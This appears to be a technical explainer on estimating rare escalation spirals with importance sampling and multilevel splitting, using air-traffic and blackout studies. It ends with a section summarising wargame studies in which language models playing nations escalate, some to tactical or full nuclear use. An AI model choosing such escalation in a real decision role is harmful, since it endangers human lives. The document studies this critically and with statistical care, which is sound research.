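The analyst should therefore tilt both sides where possible, but an official who saw the learning runs might conclude that the analyst expects an adversary that fires readily. Suppose the opponent model fires on an ambiguous radar contact 1 percent of the time, and the proposal raises this to 20 percent. The weights correct for the change, so the final estimate still describes an opponent that fires 1 percent of the time. The tilted settings describe only the minority of encounters that spiral.

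Importance weights can correct only for choices whose probabilities are known. O'Kelly's team could tilt the distribution of drivers' policies because they had fitted it to recordings of real traffic. There are no such recordings of an adversary's control program. Swapping the opponent model for a more aggressive one therefore gives a separate estimate for a different opponent. This is not importance sampling, because no weight can convert the result back to an estimate for the original opponent.

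If the opponent model makes random choices that the analyst can't control, the same inputs can lead to a spiral in one run and not in the next. *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models* (Cao and Choe, 2018) extends the method to this case and tests it on a wind turbine simulator that uses more than 8 million random numbers per run to generate the wind. If the program runs each set of inputs once, the best proposal samples each set in proportion to its true probability times the square root of its chance of leading to a spiral. Relative to their true probabilities, inputs that lead to a spiral 1 percent of the time should therefore be sampled a tenth as often as inputs that always do.

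### Learned proposals

The methods so far fix the tilt before the run starts. A proposal that reacts to the state of the run can do better, for example by making a false alarm more likely only when the forces are close enough for it to matter. In a 2022 study, Corso, Kim and their co-authors trained a neural network to do this. At each time step, the network uses the current state to set the probabilities for the next random disturbance. Training minimises the same Kullback–Leibler divergence as the cross-entropy method and raises the threshold in the same way.

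They tested the methods on a controller that keeps a pendulum upright while random pushes disturb it for 20 time steps. The test has no second agent, but it can fail in two ways, with the pendulum falling left or right. The true probability of failure was about 2 in 100,000. Each method had 50,000 runs, and the team repeated every experiment ten times.

| Method | Average error, pushes of five fixed sizes | Average error, pushes of any size |
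|---|---|---|
| Naive Monte Carlo | 99 percent | 103 percent |
| Cross-entropy, one proposal | 51 percent | 52 percent |
| Neural network, one proposal | 22 percent | 51 percent |
| Neural network, two proposals | 18 percent | 10 percent |
| Neural network, four proposals | 11 percent | 14 percent |

With pushes of any size, a single network learned only one direction of fall. Its estimates were 51 percent too low on average and varied by only about 2 percentage points between repetitions. Adding a second network let each learn a different direction. The program assigns each run to the network most likely to have produced it and trains each network on the runs assigned to it. To compute a run's weight, it divides by the average of the two networks' probabilities for that run.

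Corso and colleagues found in early experiments that the networks failed when there were many disturbances to choose at each step, which is a serious limit for two forces with dozens of sensors each. The survey describes a different use of learning, by Uesato and colleagues, that might suit trained control programs. Versions of a program saved partway through training fail more often than the finished one, but in related ways. A second network can learn from these failures which conditions are dangerous, and the analyst can then sample those conditions more often when testing the finished program.

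More recent work replaces simple families of distributions with deep generative models. *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (2025), a lecture on the safety of autonomous systems, covers one such method. A generative model trained on failed runs can produce complete new ones, and a single model can represent several routes to failure. To serve as a proposal, the model must also give the exact probability of each run it produces, because the importance weight is calculated from that probability. Normalising flows, which transform simple random numbers by reversible steps, provide it directly. Calculating it for diffusion models, which gradually turn noise into a plausible run, takes a lot of computation, so they are easier to use for finding routes to a spiral than for estimating how often spirals occur.

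### Settling on one route

If the learning runs miss a route to a spiral, the cross-entropy method can exclude that route from the final runs. For example, the sensor fault from the previous section has a 3 in a million chance per trigger and always causes a spiral. Even if the analyst now knows about the fault and includes its probability among the settings to learn, the 3,000 learning runs will almost certainly not contain it. The method sets the refitted probability to the weighted share of elite runs in which the fault occurred. That share is then zero, so the fault cannot occur in the final runs. The estimate will be about 0.7 in a million instead of 3.7, however many final runs the analyst makes.

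O'Kelly's team moved only 80 percent of the way to the new settings in each round, which prevents an exact zero. But after three rounds, the fault would still be 125 times rarer than in the true model. A better safeguard is to never let the proposal make a fault rarer than it is in the true model. It is even better to start some of the learning from spirals a search has already found, so that the first elite runs include every known route.

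The analyst can detect a missed route from the output only if the method settles on different routes in different runs. The analyst should therefore repeat the whole procedure, including the learning, with several seeds. If the learned settings differ between repetitions, or the estimates form two clusters, there is probably more than one route. Repeating only the final step would not reveal this. *Rare Events via Cross-Entropy Population Monte Carlo* (2021) fits several proposals separately and combines them, which reduces the risk of missing a route.

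### Too few elite runs

The 93 elite runs in the third round of the two-force example have an effective sample size of only about 10, because a few of the shorter chains have most of the total weight. That is enough to fit one number, since any set of chains of 50 or more gives a ratio of at least 0.98, but far too few to fit several hundred. In their second experiment, O'Kelly's team fitted roughly 500 settings with only 10 elite runs per round, and relied on tight limits on how far each setting could move.

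Kroese's team gives an example of the method failing without such limits. Each of 80 components fails with probability 0.1, and the rare event is that at least 48 fail. The best proposal raises every probability to 0.6. The cross-entropy method used 10,000 runs per round and a ρ of 1 percent, which left about 100 elite runs to fit 80 probabilities. The learned values scattered widely. A typical final estimate was 3 × 10⁻²⁸, with a reported relative error of 30 percent. The true value is 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸, so the reported error was far too small. Chan and Kroese (2010) trace such failures to degenerate weights.

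A different learning method solved this problem with a fifth of the runs. It starts from one known failure, changes one random input at a time, and keeps only changes that still end in failure. This produces unweighted samples from the ideal proposal. The resulting estimate was 7.96 × 10⁻²⁸, with a relative error of 1 percent. For escalation spirals, a search could find the first spiral to start from, but each change would require a new simulator run.

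A shortage of elite runs is fairly easy to detect. The settings jump around from round to round instead of converging, and settings that should make no difference drift away from their true values. The analyst can test for this by adding a dummy input that affects nothing, such as the colour of a ship. If the method strongly shifts the distribution of that input, the other learned settings are unreliable too. The analyst can then use more runs per round or fewer settings. *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* (Uribe, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2020) takes the second approach, using information about the failures to reduce the number of dimensions.

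### Coordinated behaviour

More runs don't help if the family of distributions can't describe how spirals happen. Suppose five radars each point in one of ten directions at random, and a spiral occurs only if all five point the same way, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. In runs that spiral, each radar on its own is still equally likely to point in any direction. A program that refits each radar separately therefore learns nothing, however many elite runs it has.

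The outcome may be worse with few elite runs. If most of them happen to point north, the program will tilt all five radars north, find many spirals, and report about a tenth of the true probability.

Many cross-entropy studies, including O'Kelly's, treat the inputs as independent in this way. The survey by Corso's team describes a similar problem in traffic simulations, where a method that analyses each road user separately and then combines the results can miss their joint behaviour. The radar problem could be solved with a mixture of ten proposals, one for each direction, or with a proposal that samples the first radar's direction and then samples the others conditional on it.

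If the family is too simple, the threshold usually stops rising well short of a spiral, or the share of spirals stays low after the settings have converged. In the radar example, the share would stay at 1 in 10,000. A shortage of elite runs can look similar, so the analyst can double the number of runs per round to tell the two apart. If the settings become steadier but spirals remain just as rare, the analyst needs a different family.

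## Multilevel splitting: copying the runs that come close

Multilevel splitting runs the model with its original probabilities, whereas importance sampling and the cross-entropy method alter them and then correct for the change. The program saves the runs that come closest to a spiral and starts several copies of each from the point it had reached. Every copy continues with new random numbers. Most get no closer to a spiral, but the program copies the few that do and repeats the process. According to *Short-Term Reliability Evaluation of Generating Systems Using Fixed-Effort Generalized Splitting* (2020), the main advantage over importance sampling is that nobody has to find a good proposal distribution.

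### Fixed levels

Splitting needs a score, which is a number computed from the state of a run that says how close it is to a spiral. It also needs levels, the values of the score at which the program copies runs. A run has to pass the lower levels to reach the higher ones, so the probability of a spiral is a product:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the probability that a run reaches the first level. Each later factor p_k is the probability that a run reaches level k, given that it has reached level k − 1. The factors can all be fairly large even if p is tiny, and fairly large probabilities take little computation to estimate.

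With fixed levels, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Start N runs from the trigger and continue each one until it reaches the first level or ends.
2. Save the complete state of every run that reaches the level, at the moment it does so. The fraction of runs that got there is the estimate of p₁.
3. Pick N of the saved states at random, allowing repeats, and continue from each with new random numbers until it reaches the next level or ends. The fraction that succeeds is the estimate of the next factor.
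4. Repeat step 3 up to the last level, then multiply the fractions.

If no run reaches the next level, the estimate is zero. Specialists call this extinction.

In the two-force example with m = 0.5, the simplest score is the length of the chain so far. Levels at 5, 12, 20, 30, 40 and 50 engagements divide the problem into six steps of similar difficulty:

| Level | Probability of reaching it from the level before | Probability of reaching it from the trigger |
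|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.1 percent | 8.1 in 100 |
| 12 | 9.3 percent | 7.5 in 1,000 |
| 20 | 11.0 percent | 8.2 in 10,000 |
| 30 | 8.5 percent | 7.0 in 100,000 |
| 40 | 9.8 percent | 6.8 in 1 million |
| 50 | 10.7 percent | 7.3 in 10 million |

López (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, gives an engineering approximation for the accuracy:

relative error ≈ √( Σ (1 − p_k) / (p_k N) )

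Six ideal levels, each with a probability of 0.095, give an overall probability of about 7.3 in ten million. The formula gives a relative error of 10 percent with about 5,700 runs per level, or 34,000 partial runs altogether. Naive Monte Carlo needs 137 million full runs for the same error.

The number of levels matters little once there are enough of them. The table shows the total number of partial runs needed for a relative error of 10 percent if all levels are equally hard.

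| Number of levels | Probability of each | Total partial runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (naive Monte Carlo) | 7.3 in 10 million | 137 million |
| 2 | 0.00085 | 470,000 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 99,000 |
| 6 | 0.095 | 34,000 |
| 9 | 0.21 | 31,000 |
| 18 | 0.46 | 39,000 |

Spacing levels too far apart is a worse mistake than spacing them too closely, because it risks extinction. López also argues for levels that are meaningful to the people who use the result, even if this makes the method less efficient. For two forces, these might be the first return fire, the first loss of a crewed vehicle and the point at which a commander can no longer intervene. The probabilities of passing from each level to the next would then show where escalation most often stops.

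### Letting the runs set the levels

Choosing good levels in advance requires a rough idea of the answer. Adaptive multilevel splitting avoids this by setting the levels from the runs themselves. Gozzo (2025), in *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, describes the procedure for a population of N runs and a number K, which is at most half of N:

1. Simulate N runs to their natural end and give each one the highest score it reached along the way.
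2. Set the level Z at the K-th lowest of these scores.
3. Remove the K worst runs. Replace each with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor, restarted from the moment the survivor first reached Z, with new random numbers from there on.
4. Multiply a running weight, which starts at 1, by (N − K)/N.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until Z reaches the last level. The estimate is the running weight times the fraction of the final runs that are spirals.

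Removing a fixed fraction each time makes every level equally hard to reach, which lowers the variance, as *Approximating committor functions* (2026) explains.

When K is 1 and N is large, Gozzo gives lower and upper bounds on the variance. At best, the relative error is √(−ln p / N). For the two-force example, −ln p is 14.1, so about 1,400 runs could give a relative error of 10 percent, though the program would remove and replace a run about 20,000 times. At worst, the variance is twice that of naive Monte Carlo with N runs. Adaptive splitting with a bad score can therefore be less accurate than no splitting, and it takes more computation because of the copies.

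Gozzo applied the method to binary options, which pay a fixed sum if a price passes a set value. For options that hardly ever pay out, the method was up to 200 times as efficient as naive Monte Carlo.

Ties are common in simulations that move in discrete steps, as engagement simulators do, and they need special treatment. Out of 1,000 first runs of the two-force example, about 607 end at the trigger with a chain length of 1. If K is 50, the 50th lowest score is 1, which all 607 runs share. The program has to remove all 607 and multiply the weight by 393/1,000. Removing only 50 of them and multiplying by 950/1,000 would give a wrong answer. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, warn that the handling of ties strongly affects the quality of the estimate.

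### When the estimate is unbiased

According to Blom, Bakker and Krystul, splitting with fixed levels gives an unbiased estimate if the simulation has the strong Markov property. In practice, this means the saved state must be complete. The lack of bias is not obvious, because the estimate is a product of fractions that depend on each other. The runs that reach one level supply the starting points for the next, so an unusually lucky set affects the later fractions.

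Bréhier and colleagues prove that adaptive splitting is also unbiased, with any score and any number of runs. Earlier proofs assumed a perfect score, which nobody has in practice. The new proof requires that every spiral have a score beyond the last level and that the program choose at random which survivors to copy. Gozzo notes that any fixed rule for choosing them, such as always copying the best run, introduces bias. López's version, which stops work at each level once enough runs have succeeded, also has a small bias that shrinks as the required number of successes grows.

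An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth nearly every time. Bréhier and colleagues tried several scores on the same problem and sometimes got confidence intervals that did not overlap, although every score gives the right answer on average. Specialists call this "apparent bias". With a poor score, a few dozen repetitions may include none of the rare high estimates that balance the many low ones, as with very uneven weights in importance sampling. Bréhier and colleagues recommend comparing results from different scores, since a disagreement can only come from too few repetitions or a programming error.

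### Choosing the score

The number of engagements so far is a poor score on its own. In the two-force example, a run's chance of escalating further also depends on how many engagements the other side has yet to respond to. Suppose two runs have both reached 20 engagements, with one still unanswered in the first run and ten in the second. The first run ends if its one unanswered engagement provokes no response, so it is less likely to escalate further than the second.

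The exact probabilities follow from a generalisation of the Borel distribution. If u engagements are unanswered, the total number of engagements T in the chains they start, including themselves, has the distribution

P(T = n) = (u/n) e^(−mn) (mn)^(n−u) / (n − u)!

A run with 20 engagements becomes a spiral if T is at least 30 + u. With m = 0.5, this gives:

| Unanswered engagements, out of 20 | Probability of a spiral |
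|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 5 | 1 in 760 |
| 10 | 1 in 87 |

The run with ten unanswered engagements is about 200 times as likely to become a spiral as the run with one, but the count gives them the same score, so the program copies them equally often. Most copies of the run with one unanswered engagement are wasted. The estimate depends heavily on whether the sample happens to include a few runs like the one with ten.

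The formula for the relative error does not account for this, because it assumes that all runs at the same level have equal prospects. With levels based on the count, 5,700 runs per level give a relative error of about 16 percent instead of 10, and reducing it to 10 percent takes nearly three times as many runs. The total is still under a million engagements, compared with 275 million for naive Monte Carlo.

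The ideal score is the probability of a spiral from the current state, which mathematicians call the committor. With this score, all runs at the same level are equally likely to spiral. Like the ideal proposal in importance sampling, it is unavailable in practice, because anyone who could compute it would already know the probability of a spiral from the trigger, which is what we want to estimate. But a score only has to rank states roughly by this probability. For two forces, a reasonable first attempt would combine the length of the chain, the number of unanswered engagements, the weapons in flight and the distance between the forces.

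Chemists have worked for years on approximating the committor to study how molecules change from one stable shape to another. *Enhanced Sampling in the Age of Machine Learning*, a 2025 review, describes the most direct approach, which is to start a batch of runs from each of many states, record the fraction that reach the event, and train a model to predict that fraction from features of the state. Ma and Dinner did this early on with a neural network whose inputs were distances and angles within a molecule. Peters and Trout used a simpler model, a weighted sum of features passed through an S-shaped curve. An analyst could fit this simpler model to an engagement simulator with a few thousand labelled states, and its weights would be easy to interpret.

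For most states in an engagement, the probability of an escalation spiral is close to zero. A model that predicts zero for all of them can have a tiny average error but is useless as a score, because splitting needs to distinguish a probability of one in 10,000 from one in a million. *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) lists a method by Mitchell and Rotskoff that fits the logarithm of this probability, called the committor, which gives small values more weight.

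A learned score doesn't have to be very accurate. In *Ceci n'est pas un committor, yet it samples like one*, Trizio, Rossi and Parrinello (2026) replaced their usual training method, which can take a lot of computation, with one that takes less and does not formally aim at the exact committor. The function it learned still guided their simulations well. This is only indirect support for learned scores in splitting, because they were pushing molecules over barriers rather than copying runs. Bréhier and colleagues' theorem is stronger support, since it guarantees that a mistaken score can't bias the estimate. To keep that guarantee, the analyst should finish training before the final runs start and give every spiral the maximum score, whatever the model predicts.

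The first training set is hard to obtain because ordinary runs contain no spirals to learn from. One solution is to run splitting with a crude score first, then train a better score on the states saved at the higher levels.

### The iFly study

The closest tested case of many self-directed agents comes from air traffic. iFly, a European research project, studied a concept in which aircraft keep themselves apart without a controller on the ground. Each aircraft plans and broadcasts its own route, detects conflicts with the others and changes course to avoid them. Every change alters the situation for the other aircraft, much as one force's response alters it for the other. Blom and Bakker (2011), in *Final Report on Monte Carlo speed-up studies*, describe the simulations they ran at NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory, to estimate how often such aircraft would collide. Their model has 164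 parameters and covers pilots' reaction times, navigation errors and equipment failures. Their simulations used a form of splitting called an interacting particle system, in which each "particle" is a complete simulated encounter and the levels are decreasing distances between aircraft.

They compared splitting with naive Monte Carlo in three kinds of traffic, using the same two workstations. The dense traffic in the table is three times as dense as a busy sector in 2005.

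| Traffic | Naive Monte Carlo | Splitting | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, head-on | 28 million runs, 12 hours | 800,000 particles, 1 hour | Splitting, for rare events |
| Eight aircraft, converging on one point | 14 million runs, 207 hours | 180,000 particles, 7.5 hours | Naive Monte Carlo |
| Dense random traffic | 3,560 runs, 1 hour | 570,000 particles, 180 hours | Splitting, but neither reached a collision |

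Splitting worked well with two aircraft. The lowest probability it estimated was 1.4 in ten billion, which took one hour. Blom and Bakker calculate that naive Monte Carlo would have needed 70 billion runs for a similar estimate, or about 30,000 hours (three and a half years), so nobody could check the estimate by running those simulations.

With eight aircraft, all flying towards the opposite side of a circle about 320 kilometres across, naive Monte Carlo gave better results, but the comparison is uneven because it ran for 207 hours and splitting ran for 7.5. At the same speed, naive Monte Carlo would have completed only about 500,000 runs in 7.5 hours, and Blom and Bakker don't report how splitting compares with that. They could not simply have given splitting more time with a larger population, because every particle has to store the state of all eight aircraft, including the information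 each has received about the others' routes, and 15,000 particles per run already filled the 40 gigabytes of memory in each machine. Naive Monte Carlo avoids this limit because it can discard each run's state when the run ends.

Blom and Bakker simulated dense traffic as eight aircraft in a box 62 nautical miles wide. An aircraft that leaves on one side re-enters on the other, which imitates an endless sky. In hundreds of hours of splitting, at three and six times the 2005 density, the closest approach was 2 nautical miles, reached in only one run. A collision in this model requires two aircraft to come within 0.054 nautical miles (about 100 metres) of each other, so the study has no estimate of the probability of a collision in dense traffic. They expected equipment failures to begin to matter at some smaller distance, which this form of splitting could not reach.

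Splitting still did better than naive Monte Carlo in dense traffic. In a variant where the aircraft kept 5 nautical miles apart instead of 3, splitting used about twice as many particles as naive Monte Carlo used runs and took twice as long, but it could estimate frequencies 50 times lower.

The levels also had to change when the aircraft's planning changed. In an earlier concept, the first three levels depended on predictions, such as whether two aircraft would come within 5 nautical miles of each other in the next eight minutes. The iFly aircraft planned conflict-free routes so far ahead that they were rarely predicted to come that close. Blom and Bakker replaced the eight old levels with 13 based only on actual distance, starting at 6 nautical miles. Dense traffic needed 15, which they chose with the help of naive runs. An analyst who updates one force's control program will therefore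 probably need to revise the score too. For example, if the new program holds fire until it has confirmed a target twice, a level based on the first radar lock no longer marks progress towards a spiral.

### Rare equipment failures

Plain splitting fails when the event depends on a condition that almost never occurs in the first set of runs. Blom and colleagues had this problem in 2007 when they simulated two aircraft flying head-on under the earlier concept. Plain splitting typically found no run that reached the fourth of eight levels, so its estimate was zero. In nearly all the encounters that did go further, the communication system that both aircraft relied on had failed. This failure was so rare that the first set of runs hardly ever included it, and copying runs without the failure doesn't make it more likely.

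Their remedy, hierarchical splitting, combines splitting with importance sampling. The simulator had about 10²⁵ possible combinations of working and failed components, far too many to treat one by one. They grouped them into four classes, according to whether shared communications were up or down and whether the first aircraft's decision-making was working. The program then does three things differently:

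- It keeps 5,000 runs in each class at every level, so the rare classes never disappear from the population.
- It switches runs between classes more often than would happen in reality, and gives each run a weight to correct for this.
- When it copies runs, it fills each class separately and adjusts the weights so that each class keeps its true share of the probability.

Ten repetitions gave an average collision probability of 1.9 in ten million, with a standard deviation of 0.08 in ten million. The hardest step was from the third level to the fourth, which only about 2.7 in 10,000 runs completed. Encounters in which only shared communications had failed made up 98.4 percent of the total. When Blom and colleagues made the equipment a hundred times more reliable, the collision probability also fell a hundredfold. The iFly study used this method for its two-aircraft result too, but not for its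 dense traffic simulations, because nobody had extended the method to more than two aircraft.

A simpler option is to compute each case separately. *Close proximity and collision risk assessment of drones and urban air mobility*, by Stroeve, Bakker and colleagues, does this for drones and air taxis south of Paris. They run a separate set of simulations for each combination of working and failed region-wide systems, such as satellite navigation. They use splitting within each set, then combine the results in the same way as for encounters with and without jamming. Two systems give four combinations, but ten would give 1,024, so this method suits a short list of failures.

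Like a proposal that forces the shared sensor fault, both methods help only with failures that someone has thought of.

### Cascading blackouts

A cascade of power failures suits splitting because it advances in stages. In *Splitting Method for Speedy Simulation of Cascading Blackouts*, Kim, Bucklew and Dobson (2013) stop the simulation after each stage, resample from the cascades that are still growing, and continue. This let them estimate the probabilities of larger blackouts than other methods could.

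Blackouts also show how a simple count can favour the wrong runs. *The impact of a network split on cascading failure processes* (Sloothaak, Borst and Zwart, 2018) studies a grid that breaks into two parts when the first line fails. The split in the title is this break, not the simulation method. A large blackout most likely happens in one part alone if the limit is well below the size of the larger part, but both parts must fail on a large scale if the limit exceeds that size.

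Suppose the parts have 700 and 300 lines, and the event is that at least 800 fail. If 600 lines have failed in the larger part and the cascade in the smaller part has stopped at 10, the run can reach at most 710 failures, so it cannot produce the event. But a score that counts failed lines ranks it above a run with 400 and 150 failures in which both cascades are still growing. The same problem could arise when forces fight in two separate areas with limited ammunition. A better score would track each area separately and count the engagements still possible there.

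### Reusing the saved states

The states that splitting saves have a second use, which López shows on the wireless network mentioned earlier. The network fails if its delay stays above a threshold for five seconds. The score rises from 0 to 1 as the delay approaches the threshold, then from 1 to 2 as the time above it approaches five seconds. The levels were at 0.1, 1, 1.5 and 2.

When a run first crossed the threshold, the program tried several recovery policies from that saved state, running 25 continuations for each. It then chose the policy that best balanced a lower chance of failure against the policy's own cost. It chose mild policies when the network was under little stress and more forceful ones when stress was high.

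An analyst could use the saved states to test ways of stopping a spiral. Starting from a few hundred states saved at 20 engagements, the program could compare what happens if one side pauses its fire for a minute, if both do, or if neither does. Ordinary runs would hardly ever reach such states. López points out that the comparison is fair only if every option starts from the same states and uses the same levels. It also covers only interventions that begin at 20 engagements, because each run followed the original policy until then.

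Computing time can also be reduced when a simulation has both a fast, approximate version and a slow, precise one. In *A Multilevel Interacting Particle System Method for the estimation of Failure Probabilities*, Aylwin and Pinto (2026) use fast approximations for most samples and the precise calculation only for samples close to the boundary between failure and success. They tested the method on equations from physics. It would work for engagements only if a coarse simulator, such as one with longer time steps, gave nearly the same outcome as the detailed one. It may not, because small timing changes can decide whether a unit fires.

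### Sudden jumps

Splitting divides a rare event into steps that are less rare, so it doesn't help when the event happens in a single step. The shared sensor fault is the extreme case, since it takes a run past every level at once.

With 5,700 runs per level, only the first 5,700 start at the trigger, so only they can contain the fault. The chance that at least one of them does is 1.7 percent. Otherwise, the estimate is about 0.7 in a million, when the true probability is 3.7 in a million. If the fault does occur in one run, that run's copies always pass the later levels and soon replace the others. The estimate then jumps to about 1 in 5,700, which is nearly 50 times too high. Adding levels or improving the score would not reduce either error.

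Smaller jumps are less of a problem. If a force answers one shot with a salvo of 25, a chain can go from 8 engagements to 33 and skip the levels at 12, 20 and 30. The program must count such a run as having reached all three levels and copy it from the state in which it landed. If most spirals grow through salvos like this, the levels in between help little, and the main difficulty is estimating the probability of the salvo. Importance sampling can then raise that probability directly in the simulation, while splitting handles the rest of the chain.

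### Copies with few ancestors

Copies of the same run share everything that happened before the copying. With each level, the surviving runs descend from fewer of the original ones. In the two-force example, with six ideal levels and 5,700 runs at each, about 540 runs end as spirals, and they descend from about 145 of the original 5,700. With 100 runs per level, the nine or ten spirals would typically descend from about three of the original 100.

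Shared ancestry does little harm in the two-force example, because every run starts the same way. In a detailed simulation, the starting positions, the weather and the mode of each control program may all be set at the start. If all the spirals descend from three starting positions, the estimate depends heavily on which three they were, and the 100 runs at the last level provide far less information than 100 independent runs would. An analyst looking for the causes of these spirals might also conclude that a particular distance between the forces is dangerous, when it is only the distance at which one ancestor happened to start.

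The program can detect the problem by giving each original run a number and passing it on to the copies. If only a few numbers remain at the last level, the population is too small or the score ranks the wrong runs highly early on. Using more runs per level helps, but memory limits how many are possible. Repeating the procedure with new starting runs is often easier, because each repetition can reuse the same memory. For the dense traffic, Blom and Bakker compared one large population, spread over 12 processors, with separate smaller ones and found no difference in the results.

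### Hidden state

Splitting gives the wrong answer if the copies omit part of the state, and the error compounds at every level. If each restart lowers the chance of reaching the next level by 20 percent, five restarts reduce the estimate to about a third of the true value. Repeating the procedure would not reveal the error, because every repetition would have it too. For a control program built on a language model, the state includes the whole transcript so far.

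A variable can also be present in the copies but missing from the score. Suppose that each force switches to a heightened alert after it loses a unit, and responds more readily from then on. If the score uses only the number of engagements and the number left unanswered, two runs with 20 engagements and three unanswered ones get the same score, even if only one has forces on heightened alert and is therefore much more likely to become a spiral. Omitting a variable from the score leaves the estimate unbiased, unlike failing to save it, but it increases the variance and can cause the apparent bias that Bréhier and colleagues describe. To look for such variables, the analyst can start a few dozen continuations from each saved state at one level and check whether the states whose continuations most often reach the next level have something in common.

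## When language models make the decisions

A force's control program can also be a language model, a neural network that writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. The simulator describes the situation in words, the model writes its reasoning and an order, and the simulator carries out the order. Using a language model makes runs slow and expensive. A saved state must also include the transcript, the text of everything the model has read and written so far, because that is the model's memory of the encounter.

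In the published crisis games, escalation is often so common that nobody would need a rare-event method to find it.

### Crisis games between models

Rivera and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2024, with models that are now obsolete. Eight copies of the same model each led a fictional nation for 14 turns. On each turn, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. A separate model, GPT-3.5, then wrote a summary of the consequences to include in the next turn's prompts. All five models tested showed some escalation, often suddenly, and most escalated even in a scenario that began without a conflict. Nuclear attacks were rare. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 with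 12 newer models, and that stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk.

Payne set three language models against each other in February 2026. Each pair played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, and each announced an intention before choosing an action, which could differ from the announcement. To represent accidents, the simulator occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

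Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of its game against itself. Payne's percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached full nuclear war | Chose full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 2 | 0 |

The accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars, though the model had already chosen very escalatory actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time, according to *Shall we play a game?*, Payne's (2026) summary of the study.

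At least 16 of the 21 games (76 percent) involved tactical nuclear use, since 32 of the 42 sides reached it. Payne summarizes this as almost all games. The 95 percent that others cite for tactical use is, in the study's main results, the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and posturing.

League and Dawson (2026) got a different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*. Their models played two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war, although there were nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red also had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game went nuclear. Nobody seems to have published a direct rerun of Payne's tournament, and League and Dawson's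 game differed from it in at least two ways. Their game began without set goals, and players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu.

### What 21 games can show

One of Payne's 21 games contained a deliberate choice of full nuclear war. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with this. Its lower end is the rate at which one or more such games in 21 would have a probability of only 2.5 percent, and its upper end is the rate at which one or fewer would:

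1 − (1 − p)²¹ = 0.025 and (1 − p)²¹ + 21p(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.025

The solutions are 0.1 percent and 24 percent, so the true rate could be anywhere from one game in 800 to about one in four. If it is one in 21, estimating it with a relative error of 10 percent would take 2,000 games. Payne's models generated about 780,000 words, or 37,000 per game, so 2,000 games would produce about 74 million.

The interval also assumes that the games are independent draws from one population. Payne spread the games over seven scenarios and several pairings of models, so the rate describes that mixture.

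The differences between models are also uncertain because the samples are small. Payne describes Claude as having a firm line against full nuclear war, but Claude never choosing it in 14 attempts is compatible with a rate of up to 19 percent. Excluding accidents, one of the three models chose full nuclear war once and the other two never did, which is little evidence that they differ.

League and Dawson had only a few runs of each version, which they acknowledge is too few to establish the cause. Suppose three runs had the explicit objective and all went nuclear, while three runs lacked it and none did. Even if the objective made no difference, when three of six runs go nuclear, there is a one in 20 chance that they are the three with the objective.

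### Asking for one decision many times

Repeating a single decision takes much less computation than repeating a whole game. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. They asked each model every multiple-choice question five times, with the options in random order. In the crisis scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. No model chose to use them in more than 1.9 percent of answers.

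The 1.9 percent rate is far lower than Payne's rates, which are per game, partly because a game contains many decisions. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision had an independent 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, 45 percent of games would include it. Decisions within a game aren't independent, because one side's escalation changes what the other reads next, so testing single answers can't replace running full games.

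The answers were also unstable, with all five agreeing on only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. Random sampling probably explains part of this, and the changing order of the options may also contribute. An analyst who asks each question once would mistake some of this noise for a stable preference.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, fixed the first nine rounds of a game and asked nine models for the tenth move, 30 times per condition. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory. In a version where that side would win even without launching, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched and GPT-5.2 always did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 40 percent of the time when prompted in English and never when prompted in Japanese.

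### Player, prompt or adjudicator

League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the objectives in the game rather than from the models' dispositions. They quote *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), in which Panda and Reddie blame training text that they think contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation.

Touchent's results suggest that both the model and the prompt matter. All nine models had the same instruction to win, yet their launch rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent, so the objective can't be the whole explanation. But the prompt had a large effect on some models. Telling Sonnet to write all its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 percent. The rate was 37 percent when Sonnet was told to reason in Japanese in an otherwise identical English prompt.

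Touchent's experiment had no adjudicator, the person or program that decides what happens after each move, so a model can escalate without one. But in Rivera's games, GPT-3.5 was the adjudicator, and it may have raised the level of escalation for all the players. If it described an ambiguous troop movement as a provocation, all eight nations would receive that description on the next turn. Because GPT-3.5 adjudicated every game, it doesn't explain why the players differed.

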